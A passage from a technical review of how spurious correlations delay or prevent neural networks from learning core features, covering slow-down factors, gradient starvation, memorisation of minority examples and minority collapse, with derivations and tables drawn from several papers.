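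These formulas describe the start of training, not the total time needed to learn the core feature, so they can't rule out a bend at 80% for other degrees. But they give no reason to expect one. The finding that simpler spurious features cause longer delays suggests that the useful range of ρ depends on the gap in difficulty, so the 80% figure is best treated as a description of these tasks. Testing it would mean varying ρ at several difficulty gaps and plotting training time against m on a logarithmic axis.

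The training algorithm also matters. Vasudeva and colleagues used the same kind of dataset at ρ = 90%, with a core staircase of degree 8 and a single spurious bit. At the lowest training loss that both SGD and Adam reached, the decoded core correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. The SGD network's test accuracy was 89.6%, almost exactly what the spurious bit alone would give on data with the same correlation.

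## Theory of when the core feature is learned

### The slow-down factor, step by step

Qiu and colleagues derive the slow-down factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) in a short calculation. They consider a network that classifies inputs as +1 or −1 and has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one. The sign of the network's output is its prediction, and the logistic function φ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts an output of size g into the probability it assigns to that prediction.

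1. Find the output at which the spurious part of the network settles. The spurious feature suggests the right label in a share ρ of examples, so following it with an output of size g gives an average loss of −ρ log φ(g) − (1 − ρ) log φ(−g). This is lowest when φ(g) = ρ, which means g = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).
2. Work out how strongly each example pulls on the rest of the network. With this loss, the pull is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. That is 1 − ρ for a matching example and ρ for a counterexample.
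3. Add up the pulls. Matching examples are a share ρ of the data and contribute ρ(1 − ρ). Counterexamples are a share 1 − ρ and contribute (1 − ρ)ρ. The total is 2ρ(1 − ρ).
4. Compare this with training without a spurious correlation. The network then starts by giving each label a probability of ½, so the total pull is ½. The ratio of the two totals is 4ρ(1 − ρ).

Because the two contributions in step 3 are equal, the rest of the network in effect trains with a smaller gradient on balanced data, where only the core feature predicts the label. When m is small, the factor is about 4m, so cutting m tenfold makes the gradient towards the core feature ten times weaker.

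| ρ | Output at which the spurious part settles | Slow-down factor at first | Slow-down factor once the core part is very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

The last column is needed because the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) holds only while the rest of the network has an output near zero. As the core part becomes more confident, the best output for the spurious part falls and the slow-down eases. Qiu and colleagues' formula for this later stage reduces to 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), the square root of the first factor, when the core part is very confident. At ρ = 99%, the network learns the core feature 25 times more slowly than normal at first, but only about 5 times more slowly near the end.

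They also write that the best spurious output goes to zero in this limit, but minimising their loss gives half the output's original value. This correction supports their finding that networks keep the spurious feature after learning the core one.

The calculation assumes that the spurious part has already settled and that it sits in its own neurons. Qiu and colleagues partly support the second assumption by proving that, under certain conditions, a neuron with large weights on the spurious bits and small ones on the core bits gets no gradient towards the core bits, so it stays a spurious neuron. They do not prove that training leads to this arrangement.

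### How a fixed training budget creates a cut-off

A smooth slow-down can still produce an abrupt result because training stops at some point. The argument below is an inference from the factor, not a result from Qiu and colleagues.

Suppose learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient. A core feature that takes time T to learn without a correlation then takes T/(4m(1 − m)) with one. If training lasts k times T, the network learns the feature only if 4m(1 − m) is at least 1/k.

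| Training time, as a multiple of T | Smallest m at which the network learns the core feature |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.025% |

How sharp this cut-off is depends on the learning curve. At small m, halving m has the same effect as stopping training halfway. If accuracy stays at chance for the first half of the learning time and then climbs to its maximum, halving m near the cut-off reduces it to near chance, which would count as a threshold. If accuracy climbs slowly over a hundredfold range of training times, it will also fall slowly over a hundredfold range of m. Parities should therefore give a sharp cut-off, because knowing only some of their bits doesn't help, while staircases should give a gentler one.

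By this argument, as long as training remains stable, raising the learning rate tenfold has the same effect as training ten times longer, and lowers the cut-off tenfold. This may partly explain why cars and trucks stayed decodable at ρ = 99% for Kirichenko and colleagues but not for Vasudeva and colleagues, who used a learning rate ten times lower.

The argument also assumes that counterexamples keep their full effect on training. That is reasonable for fresh data but not for a fixed dataset, where counterexamples have little effect once the model memorises them.

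### A full training run on the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse training from the first step instead of assuming that the network has already learned the spurious feature. Inputs in their model have d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, so it is +1 when they differ. The third entry is the spurious feature and equals the label with probability 1 − m. The other entries are noise.

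The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive:

f(x) = average over neurons of a · max(0, w·x)

Here w holds a neuron's input weights and a is its output weight. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together, with new examples in every batch. LaBonte and Muthukumar track each neuron's spurious weight, which is its weight on the third entry, and its XOR weight, which is the part of w that points in a useful direction for computing the XOR. With learning rate η, training goes through three phases:

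1. **Alignment**, for about √(log d / d)/η steps. A neuron supports the spurious prediction only if its spurious weight and its output weight have the same sign. Where the signs differ at the start, the spurious weight crosses zero and they come to agree.
2. **Rapid growth**, for about (log log d)/η steps. The spurious weight grows exponentially. The XOR weight can grow by a similar percentage per step, but the spurious weight also gets an extra push from the start that is larger by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the third entry on almost all inputs.
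3. **Suppression**, for the rest of the run. The network now classifies matching examples confidently, so the spurious weight grows more slowly, and the XOR weight almost stops growing.

The XOR weight stalls for two reasons. First, matching examples pull on it more weakly, as in the slow-down factor. Second, when a neuron has a large spurious weight, the third entry alone determines whether it fires, and the updates to the XOR weight from different inputs then cancel.

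### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, if m is far below 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on matching examples and to 0% on minority examples as d grows. This holds with probability tending to one, given suitable limits on the learning rate, network width, batch size and starting weights.

The result applies after roughly (log d)/η steps, which is about how long the same kind of network needs to learn the XOR when there is no spurious feature. If the starting weights are moderately small, however, the run in the theorem is shorter by a factor of log log d. If they are very small, the number of steps matches, but LaBonte and Muthukumar expect such small weights to slow XOR learning by themselves. The theorem does not show in either case that the network would fail to learn the XOR in a longer run.

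The condition on m comes from the last phase, in which the spurious weight changes at each step by about

η · (spurious weight) · (1 − m − φ(γ))

where γ is the average margin, meaning how far the network's output is on the right side for matching examples. It is roughly the average squared spurious weight. Growth stops when φ(γ) = 1 − m = ρ, the same equilibrium that Qiu and colleagues found. For large γ, 1 − φ(γ) is about e^(−γ), so the spurious weight keeps growing as long as e^(−γ) exceeds m.

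By the end of the theorem's training run, γ reaches about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d. If m is far below that value, training ends before the counterexamples can stop the spurious weight from growing. The 1/log d boundary therefore looks like another effect of the fixed training length, and a longer run would probably move it to a smaller m.

It also doesn't give a number for real data, because "far below" 1/log d leaves an unknown constant. The value of 1/log d is 22% for d = 100, 14% for d = 1,000 and 8% for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

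### When the minority share does not shrink

If m stays constant as d grows, the spurious weight reaches its equilibrium during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that it then overshoots this equilibrium. The term in brackets turns negative, the spurious weight shrinks, and the XOR weight can grow.

The simulations fit this account. With d = 100 and ten neurons, the XOR stayed suppressed at m = 10%. At larger m, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR around step 500. In a similar simulation with 50 neurons and a large enough m, the network eventually classified both matching and minority examples perfectly.

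To estimate when the XOR takes over, they reduce the network to one representative neuron whose spurious weight is already at equilibrium. Its XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2m(1 − m) log((1 − m)/m)

and overtakes the spurious weight after

log(√γ* / starting XOR weight) / (ηR) steps, where γ* = log((1 − m)/m).

The table uses η = 0.05, the learning rate in most of their simulations, and a starting XOR weight of 0.001. It excludes the time the spurious weight needs to reach equilibrium.

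| m | R | Steps until the XOR weight overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 370 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 530 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 1,690 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 11,400 |

R equals Qiu and colleagues' slow-down factor multiplied by γ*/2. The γ*/2 appears because a stronger correlation produces a larger output weight, which passes more gradient to the XOR weight. As a result, cutting m from 1% to 0.1% reduces R by a factor of 6.6 instead of ten. Like the slow-down factor, R changes smoothly and has no threshold above m = 0.

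R peaks at about m = 18% and falls to zero at 50%. This would mean that a network can't learn the XOR when there is no spurious correlation, but that is when it learns the XOR fastest. The error comes from assuming that a neuron's output weight always equals its spurious weight in size. At m = 50% both settle at zero, so the XOR weight gets no gradient. In a real network, the output weight could grow together with the XOR weight. The formula is therefore useful only for strong correlations.

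The spurious weight also falls for a different reason in the one-neuron model. It approaches its equilibrium without overshooting and drops only when the growing XOR weight pushes it down.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the first two phases for any fixed m below 50%, but they prove suppression in the third only when m shrinks towards zero. The evidence that a network learns the XOR at larger m comes from simulations. The crossing time is approximate even for the one-neuron equations, because it ignores how the growing XOR weight affects the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this changes the time by only a limited amount, however small the starting XOR weight, but they omit the rigorous proof. The equations also treat an upper bound on the growth of the XOR weight as its actual growth, so a real network could take longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect a similar result for very wide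 networks but have not proved it.

### Is the suppressed XOR still decodable?

The theorem concerns only the network's answers, and LaBonte and Muthukumar did not measure decoded accuracy, but their proof suggests that last-layer retraining would fail. By the end of the run, each neuron's spurious weight is so large that the third entry alone determines whether the neuron fires for nearly all inputs. Among inputs with the same third entry, each neuron then outputs either zero or a weighted sum of the input, so any linear combination of neurons is also a weighted sum. A weighted sum of two bits has no correlation with their XOR, so a logistic regression fitted on balanced data would do no better than chance.

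By the definitions used here, the core feature would be absent. Before training, the XOR can be partly decodable from a wide network because its neurons respond to many combinations of entries, so training may have removed some information about the core feature. This would match Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with 32-bit strings, where an unused XOR was also hard to decode.

At larger m, the simulated networks compute the XOR in separate neurons, so last-layer retraining would have something to recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar take this as support for the assumption behind that method, but it does not extend to the extreme correlations in their theorem.

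### Perfect correlation and gradient starvation

At m = 0, the slow-down factor is zero and the equilibrium output is infinite, so the spurious part never settles. The usual explanation of what happens to the core feature is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how the most frequent features reduce the gradient available to rarer ones. In one experiment, light intensity revealed whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the network did not learn features such as whiskers, although the pictures contained them.

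Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain in *Gradient Starvation* that once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient. If one feature is enough for every example, little gradient is left for learning any other.

They illustrate this with points in a plane that form two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They then shift the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes by a small margin, and the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, using Adam and adding standard regularisers such as weight decay and dropout don't change this. A small change in the data therefore has a large effect when it makes one feature sufficient. The example has only two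 arrangements, so it doesn't show how quickly the network would change between them.

Their theorem applies to very wide networks, in what theorists call the *kernel regime*. In such a network the weights hardly move during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. How fast it learns each feature depends on that feature's strength, which reflects how prominent the feature is in this linear model. For two features whose learning is slightly coupled, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

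d(final response to the weaker feature) / d(squared strength of the stronger feature) < 0

Making the stronger feature stronger therefore reduces how much the trained network responds to the weaker one. The theorem doesn't imply that the response falls to zero. It also can't explain why a core feature would be missing from the hidden layers, because those layers stay fixed in this regime. When the hidden layers do change, the same shortage of gradient could plausibly explain why the feature never forms, but the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

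### From a few counterexamples to none

A toy calculation, which is not from these papers, connects small m with m = 0. Let the spurious output g start at zero and grow at the rate (1 − m) − φ(g), the same balance of pulls as in the XOR model. The pull towards the core feature is then (1 − m)φ(−g) + mφ(g). It is ½ without a correlation and falls to 2m(1 − m) at equilibrium. Suppose that the network has learned the core feature once the total pull over time reaches 5 for an easy feature or 20 for a hard one. The table gives the learning times in arbitrary units:

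| m | Easy core feature | Hard core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 5% | 28 | 183 |
| 1% | 64 | 783 |
| 0.1% | 127 | 6,560 |
| 0 | 152 | 485 million |

With no counterexamples (m = 0), the pull toward the core feature at time t is about 1/t, so the total pull grows only as the logarithm of time. This is still enough for the network to learn the easy feature. Removing the last counterexamples hardly delays that, because the network learns the feature before they would have made much difference. For the hard feature, removing them makes learning practically impossible.

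With a budget of 1,000 units, the network would learn the easy feature even at a perfect correlation, but would stop learning the hard one once m fell slightly below 1%. Similarly, in the Dominoes images, the difference between 7s and 9s was decodable at ρ = 100%, while the difference between cars and trucks was decodable at 99% but not at 100%. The calculation is crude because it assumes that pulls add up, whereas weights in a hidden layer often grow exponentially. But it shows how one mechanism can produce a gradual decline for one core feature and something close to a threshold for another.

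### Testing the mechanism by limiting confidence

If excessive confidence in one feature keeps a network from learning others, limiting that confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with spectral decoupling, a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty stops outputs on easy examples from becoming very large, so those examples keep contributing to the gradient.

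One test of spectral decoupling used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong for the digit, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. On blank coloured images, both networks trained on colour scored 9.4%, close to the 10% expected from using colour alone, so both had learned the colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in its colour-based predictions, and the shape of the digit could change its prediction.

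On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. These results support the mechanism but overstate how well the method would work in practice. For the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method using the test environment, and for CelebA they used a variant with four settings to tune.

Lim and colleagues show that controlling confidence can't remove every effect of an imbalance. For a linear network, they prove that as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those from squared-error training. These weights still favour larger groups if the examples within them vary. A network can therefore rely on a spurious feature for reasons other than gradient starvation.

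### How correlation strength affects the order of learning

Papers from 2026 use the kernel regime to work out which feature a network learns first. Fazla and Hashemi, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the initial speeds:

core speed = β꜀/2

spurious speed = βₛ(2ρ − 1)/2

where β꜀ and βₛ are the strengths of the two features. The core feature's initial speed doesn't depend on ρ at all. A stronger correlation changes the order of learning only by speeding up the spurious feature. Near a perfect correlation even that effect is small, because raising ρ from 99% to 100% makes the spurious feature only 2% faster. The XOR model behaves similarly, since the early growth rate of the spurious weight is about ½ − m.

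If the spurious feature is faster, the loss on minority examples rises at the start of training while the loss on matching examples falls. The spurious feature also begins to slow the core one. By an approximate calculation, the core feature's speed initially declines at a rate of

β꜀[β꜀ + βₛ(2ρ − 1)²]/8

When the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core one, this decline is 9.1 times as fast at ρ = 95% as without a correlation, 10.6 times as fast at 99% and 11 times as fast at 100%. This early form of starvation also changes smoothly with ρ.

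Fazla and Hashemi then let feature strength vary between examples. Whether the spurious feature outweighs the core feature for a given image then depends on the image as well as on ρ. A network may start learning to classify a minority image with a faint background correctly while its loss on one with a prominent background is still rising.

In Lim and colleagues' linear model of clustered data, the error along each direction of the data shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the rate for a cluster with a share π of the data is proportional to

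σ² + πd²

where σ² is again the variance within clusters and d the distance of the cluster's centre from the origin. Larger clusters are therefore learned sooner. If σ² is 1% of d², cutting a cluster's share from 10% to 1% makes learning 5.5 times slower, but cutting it from 1% to 0.1% makes it only 1.8 times slower. The variation within clusters sets a minimum speed, unlike in the slow-down factor, where the gradient keeps falling in proportion to m.

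However, if the clusters for landbirds on water and waterbirds on water lie close together, the direction that separates them has a small rate, so the network is slow to learn the distinction that the core feature requires. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that networks quickly learn shortcuts that line up with the main directions of variation in the data, while noise can distort or overwhelm core features that do not.

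In Fazla and Hashemi's formulas and in the XOR model, early training is nearly the same at ρ = 99% as at 100%. According to these theories, any sharp difference between the two correlation strengths must arise later, after the network has learned the spurious feature and the remaining gradient depends on the counterexamples.

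## The number of minority examples against their share

Lowering m in a dataset of fixed size reduces the counterexamples' contribution to the average gradient and leaves the network fewer of them to generalise from. The slow-down factor describes only the first effect, which depends on the counterexamples' share of the data. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of freshly sampled and fixed Boolean data suggests that their number also matters.

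### Designs that could separate the two

Take a dataset about the size of Waterbirds and change it in three ways:

| Change | Training images | Minority examples | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 240 | 5% |
| Replace minority examples with majority ones (the usual sweep) | 4,800 | 48 | 1% |
| Add majority examples only | 24,000 | 240 | 1% |
| Enlarge every group fivefold | 24,000 | 1,200 | 5% |

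Replacing minority examples and adding majority ones both give a minority share of m = 1%, but the first leaves 48 minority examples and the second leaves 240. If only the share mattered, the effect on the core feature would be the same in both networks. Adding majority examples would have no effect if only the count mattered, while enlarging every group would help.

The comparison depends on how training length is fixed. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, the network trains on each of the 240 counterexamples as often as it did before the majority grew, but if the number of steps is fixed, it trains on them a fifth as often. Several studies approximate parts of this design, but they mostly measure predictions rather than decoded accuracy.

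### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can memorise a few counterexamples by details such as a particular branch or a patch of noise, and so reach zero training loss without learning a general rule for the core feature.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this depends on model size. They weighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally, so a group's small share no longer reduced its weight in the average gradient. On CelebA, they varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet. On Waterbirds, they passed the features of a frozen pretrained network through a varying number of random units and trained only a final classifier.

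| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The small models could not memorise the upweighted minority examples, so they had to learn a rule that also worked for new ones, whereas the large models could memorise the examples without learning such a rule. On Waterbirds, the frozen features contained the same information about the bird at every model size, so the failure came from how the classifier used them. The CelebA networks may have lost some information about the core feature, but their test errors don't show whether they did.

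Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models learn whichever solution requires less memorisation. Suppose the background is always clear, but classifying by the bird alone gives the wrong answer for 10% of images in every group, perhaps because the bird is blurred. A classifier that follows the background must memorise every minority image, while one that follows the bird must memorise the images with blurred birds.

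| Training set | To memorise when following the background | To memorise when following the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, 50 in the minority | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 images, 500 in the minority | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 images, 50 in the minority | 50 | 10 |

In this setting, following the background gives lower error than following the core feature whenever the minority share m is below 10%, however many minority examples the dataset contains. *Freeze then Train* makes the same comparison between core noise and minority share.

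Their proof for a linear classifier has the same structure. It compares the squared size of the weights that memorising requires. This is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples if the model uses only the spurious feature, and at least a multiple of the total number of examples if it uses only the core feature. The theorem applies when m is at most 1 in 2,001 and there are at least 100 minority examples, which implies more than 200,000 training examples. It also requires enough core noise that the sign of the core feature is wrong at least 16% of the time. A large enough model then gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. These conditions are far too strict to show at what m a real network would switch from one feature to the other.

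One set of simulations with 3,000 examples varied the majority fraction (ρ) and the *spurious-core information ratio*, which is the variance of the noise in the core feature divided by the variance of the noise in the spurious feature. Larger models did worse on the minority only when both were high enough. At ρ = 90% and a ratio of 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. At ρ = 50%, larger models did better. The total stayed at 3,000, so this sweep also changed the minority's share and its number of examples together.

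Their remedy, discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest, comes closer to separating the number of minority examples from the minority share. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 224 images and cuts the minority groups from 240 images to 112, while raising their share tenfold. Large models trained on the reduced set matched or beat the best small models trained on all the data. On CelebA, the large network's worst-group error was 15.1%, with only 3.4% of the training data. Reweighting the full dataset hadn't achieved this, although it also gives the groups equal influence on the average loss. The benefit must therefore come from having fewer majority examples to fit, not just from a stronger gradient towards the minority.

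### Geometric and statistical skews

The memorisation argument depends on the core feature being noisy, because without noise a classifier that relied on the bird would have nothing to memorise. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why networks still rely on spurious features when the core feature is perfectly reliable and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes.

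Nagarajan and colleagues start with a dataset that has one core coordinate and one spurious coordinate. Each coordinate takes one of two values, one positive and one negative, so the examples occupy only four points. On this dataset, the *maximum-margin classifier*, the linear classifier that keeps the largest distance from the nearest training examples, gives no weight to the spurious coordinate at any ρ below 100%. Two properties of a training set, which they call skews, can still lead a classifier to rely on the spurious feature.

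A *geometric skew* arises because examples within a class vary. As a dataset grows, it includes more examples that are hard to separate, and a classifier needs larger weights to separate them all. Separating a small minority on the core feature therefore takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset. The solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature to classify most of the majority and the core feature just enough to correct the minority.

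Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the spurious feature is either +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious feature ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is below 1/16, the weight exceeds ½. Reversing the spurious feature then changes the output by more than 1, enough to misclassify the training examples nearest the boundary. When r is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero.

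Whether this is an effect of share or count depends on how fast the required weights grow with the number of examples. They measured this growth but did not give a general law for it. If the weights grew as the square root of the number of examples, r would be √m, and enlarging every group by the same factor would not help. If the weights levelled off in large datasets, r would approach 1 as the dataset grew, even at a fixed m. In an experiment with handwritten digits and fixed random features, accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell progressively as ρ rose from 50% to 100%.

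A *statistical skew* is the imbalance between matching and mismatched examples itself. If training stops after a finite time, this imbalance causes some reliance on the spurious feature even in the four-point dataset. Early gradient steps push the spurious weight up in proportion to 2ρ − 1. Later steps remove it, but they are small because the loss has already fallen. For data without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after training time t, the ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part is at most of the order of

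ln(ρ/m) / ln t

Because t appears inside a logarithm, halving this bound requires squaring the training time. The bound depends on the minority share, not the number of minority examples. Each tenfold cut in m adds about 2.3 to the numerator, so the bound has no threshold on a logarithmic axis.

To isolate this skew in neural networks, they built a control set in which every image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with a mismatched one. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one, which lowered m from 50% to 9% without changing the set of distinct images. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature. A smaller share is therefore harmful even when the number and variety of minority examples stay the same. The experiment tested only two values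 of m, so it can't show how the harm grows as m falls.

Both theorems concern linear classifiers on fixed features, so they can explain how a core feature can be present but unused, but not why a hidden layer would fail to form one. The duplication experiment trained the hidden layers but tested only the networks' outputs.

### Adding majority examples only

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, kept the rare class at a fixed size and enlarged the common one. They used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, with 100 positive images. The spurious feature was the hospital that supplied each image. One hospital supplied 90% of the positive images and 10% of the negative ones.

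Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest when there were equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the network then relied partly on the colour saturation typical of the hospital. A moderate surplus of negatives raised accuracy, and the four groups were more clearly separated in maps of the representation, but accuracy fell at 30 negatives per positive.

This is not a sweep of m, which stays at 10% throughout. The positives without the usual hospital stay at 10, while the negatives with it grow from 10 to 300:

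| Negatives per positive | Mismatched positives | Mismatched negatives | Mismatched positives as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.3% |

The rise in accuracy could therefore come from the extra counterexamples among the negatives. The later fall is harder to explain by a weak gradient, because Hackstein and Bender balanced each batch by class, so the 10 mismatched positives made up about 5% of what the network saw at every ratio. They attribute the fall to the effects of severe imbalance on training. One possible cause is that balanced batches repeat the same 100 positives many times while the negatives keep changing, which encourages memorisation.

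Their main experiments, which had no planted correlation, vary the count and the ratio separately. The figures are F1 scores, which combine how many positives a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right. All come from networks trained with balanced batches:

| Positives | Negatives | CelebA, smiling | CelebA, gender | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 77.6% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
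| 100 | 3,000 | 81.3% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 85.0% | 88.4% | 92.7% |
| 200 | 6,000 | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.5% |

Networks trained on 200 positives and 2,000 negatives scored 4 to 6 points higher than those trained on 100 positives and 3,000 negatives, despite having fewer images. Tripling the negatives changed the score by at most 4 points and slightly lowered it on tissue. Once batches are balanced, the number of rare examples seems to matter more than the ratio.

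Hackstein and Bender also give a reason why the number of positives matters apart from their share. Suppose an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positives is 2^(1−n). Among 10,000 independent features like this, about 20 would do so by chance with 10 positives, but only 0.02 with 20. Negatives can help rule out such coincidences because half of them also have the feature, so a larger majority has some benefit.

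### Minority collapse

The clearest derived threshold comes from research on rare classes. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analysed a simplified network in which the last hidden layer can give each training example any representation within a size limit. Some classes have n_A examples each and the others have n_B. The last layer has one weight vector per class.

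As the ratio n_A/n_B rises, the angles between the vectors of the rare classes shrink. Beyond a finite ratio the vectors become identical, so for any input, the network assigns the same probability to every rare class. Fang and colleagues call this *minority collapse*. They found the finite threshold numerically and confirmed it in trained networks, but they proved the collapse only in the limit as the ratio goes to infinity.

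They also held the rare classes at 5 or 6 images each and increased the other classes from the same size to 1,000 times as many images. As the other classes grew, test accuracy on the rare classes fell. Duplicating the rare images recovered part of the loss. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it raised accuracy on five rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2% in one network. The best result never came from the 1,000-fold duplication needed to equalise the classes, presumably because copies add weight but not variety.

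Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived an exact threshold for a related model that penalises large weights and large representations instead of limiting them. Rare classes collapse when

n_B < (Nλ)²

where N is the total number of examples and λ is the geometric mean of the two penalty strengths. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five common and five rare classes, 100 images per rare class and λ = 0.005, the formula predicts collapse once each common class exceeds 300 images. A ResNet-18 collapsed at about that point. The ratio there is only 3 to 1, because the penalty is heavy.

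Whether this is a threshold in share or in count depends on how λ changes as the dataset grows:

| Penalty λ | Condition for collapse | Effect of enlarging all classes equally |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | n_B/N below a value proportional to N | Brings collapse closer |
| Proportional to 1/√N | n_B/N below a constant | None |
| Proportional to 1/N | n_B below a constant | Prevents collapse |

For the last case, Hong and Ling also prove that the arrangement of the classes approaches that of balanced data as the dataset grows, even if the class ratio stays the same. The difference shrinks very slowly, as 1/log N. But in Fang and colleagues' version, only the relative sizes of the classes matter, because it limits the average size of the representations.

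Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, added the condition that representations can't be negative, as in most networks. With K classes, the critical number of examples in a class is (Nλ)² · K/(K − 1). Below it, the average representation of the class is zero, so the class disappears from the hidden layer as well as from the classifier. Their formula gives the margin by which the network prefers the right class. If a class has q times the critical number of examples, it simplifies to

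margin = log(K√q − K + 1)

With ten classes, the margin is 4.5 at q = 100, 3.1 at q = 10 and zero at q = 1. It therefore falls more than twice as much between q = 10 and q = 1 as between q = 100 and q = 10, and half of the larger fall occurs between q = 2 and q = 1. The threshold appears even on a logarithmic axis, so it is not an effect of the choice of axis.

### Why the collapse threshold does not transfer to groups

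Minority collapse concerns rare labels, whereas a minority group shares its label with a majority group. In these models, all examples of a class end up with exactly the same representation, so a waterbird on land would be indistinguishable from a waterbird on water. The formulas use only the size of the whole waterbird class, which is 1,113, and give no separate threshold for the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

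The models also set the representation of each training example directly instead of computing it from an image. The models include neither birds nor backgrounds, so they can't predict whether a network would use the bird or the background, or how it would classify a new image. The formula could apply to a classifier trained to name all four combinations of bird and background, but standard training doesn't use those combinations as labels.

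The two accounts predict different behaviour on the training set. Minority collapse rules out zero training error because the network gives the same answer for several rare classes, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' large models had zero training error on every group. Collapse requires a penalty strong enough that fitting rare examples isn't worthwhile, while memorisation occurs when they are easy to fit. In both accounts, the effect of a given m depends on how hard exceptions are to fit, and regularisation can make them harder to fit.

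### Enlarging the whole dataset

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied the remaining design, in which the total number of examples varies. Their theory assumes several training environments, each with a different relation between spurious features and label. An algorithm has to find the k core directions among d directions in the data. They derive a critical number of examples per environment,

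n* = C · k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where E is the number of environments, γ measures how much they differ and C is a constant. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed. If the environments don't differ at all, no amount of data identifies the core directions.

The theorem doesn't establish a sudden change, although Zhou and colleagues call the result a phase transition. Below n*/2, the worst-case error of any method stays above a constant. Above 2n*, the best method's error is at most proportional to 1/n, which declines gradually. The theorem doesn't cover the fourfold range between them. In experiments on synthetic data with 4 core directions out of 20, fast algorithms went sharply from failure to success, while an exhaustive search succeeded at nearly every size. At least part of that sharpness therefore came from the algorithm rather than from a lack of information in the data.

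They describe the improvement on ColoredMNIST as smoother. The figures below, at γ = 0.4, are accuracies on test data with a different relation between colour and label:

| Training images | Standard training | Standard training on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | not reported |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 93.0% |

By these figures, doubling from 500 to 1,000 images adds 19.5 points and doubling again adds only 1.5, which is closer to a threshold than the paper's description suggests. But the greyscale network also gains 11 points between 500 and 2,000 images, so about half of the improvement may reflect ordinary learning of digits. The middle row is also less certain, because another table in the paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 60% at 1,000 images, compared with 69% in the results for this setting.

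On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with standard training rose from 62% with 1,000 images to 74% with 5,000 and 79% with at least 10,000. If m stayed fixed, accuracy rose steadily because the minority count grew. But the usual Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain where the additional images came from.

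## Language models and reinforcement-learning agents

Outside image classification, most studies that vary the number or share of exceptions look only at the trained model's behavior to measure whether it uses the core feature. Few measure whether the model represents it.

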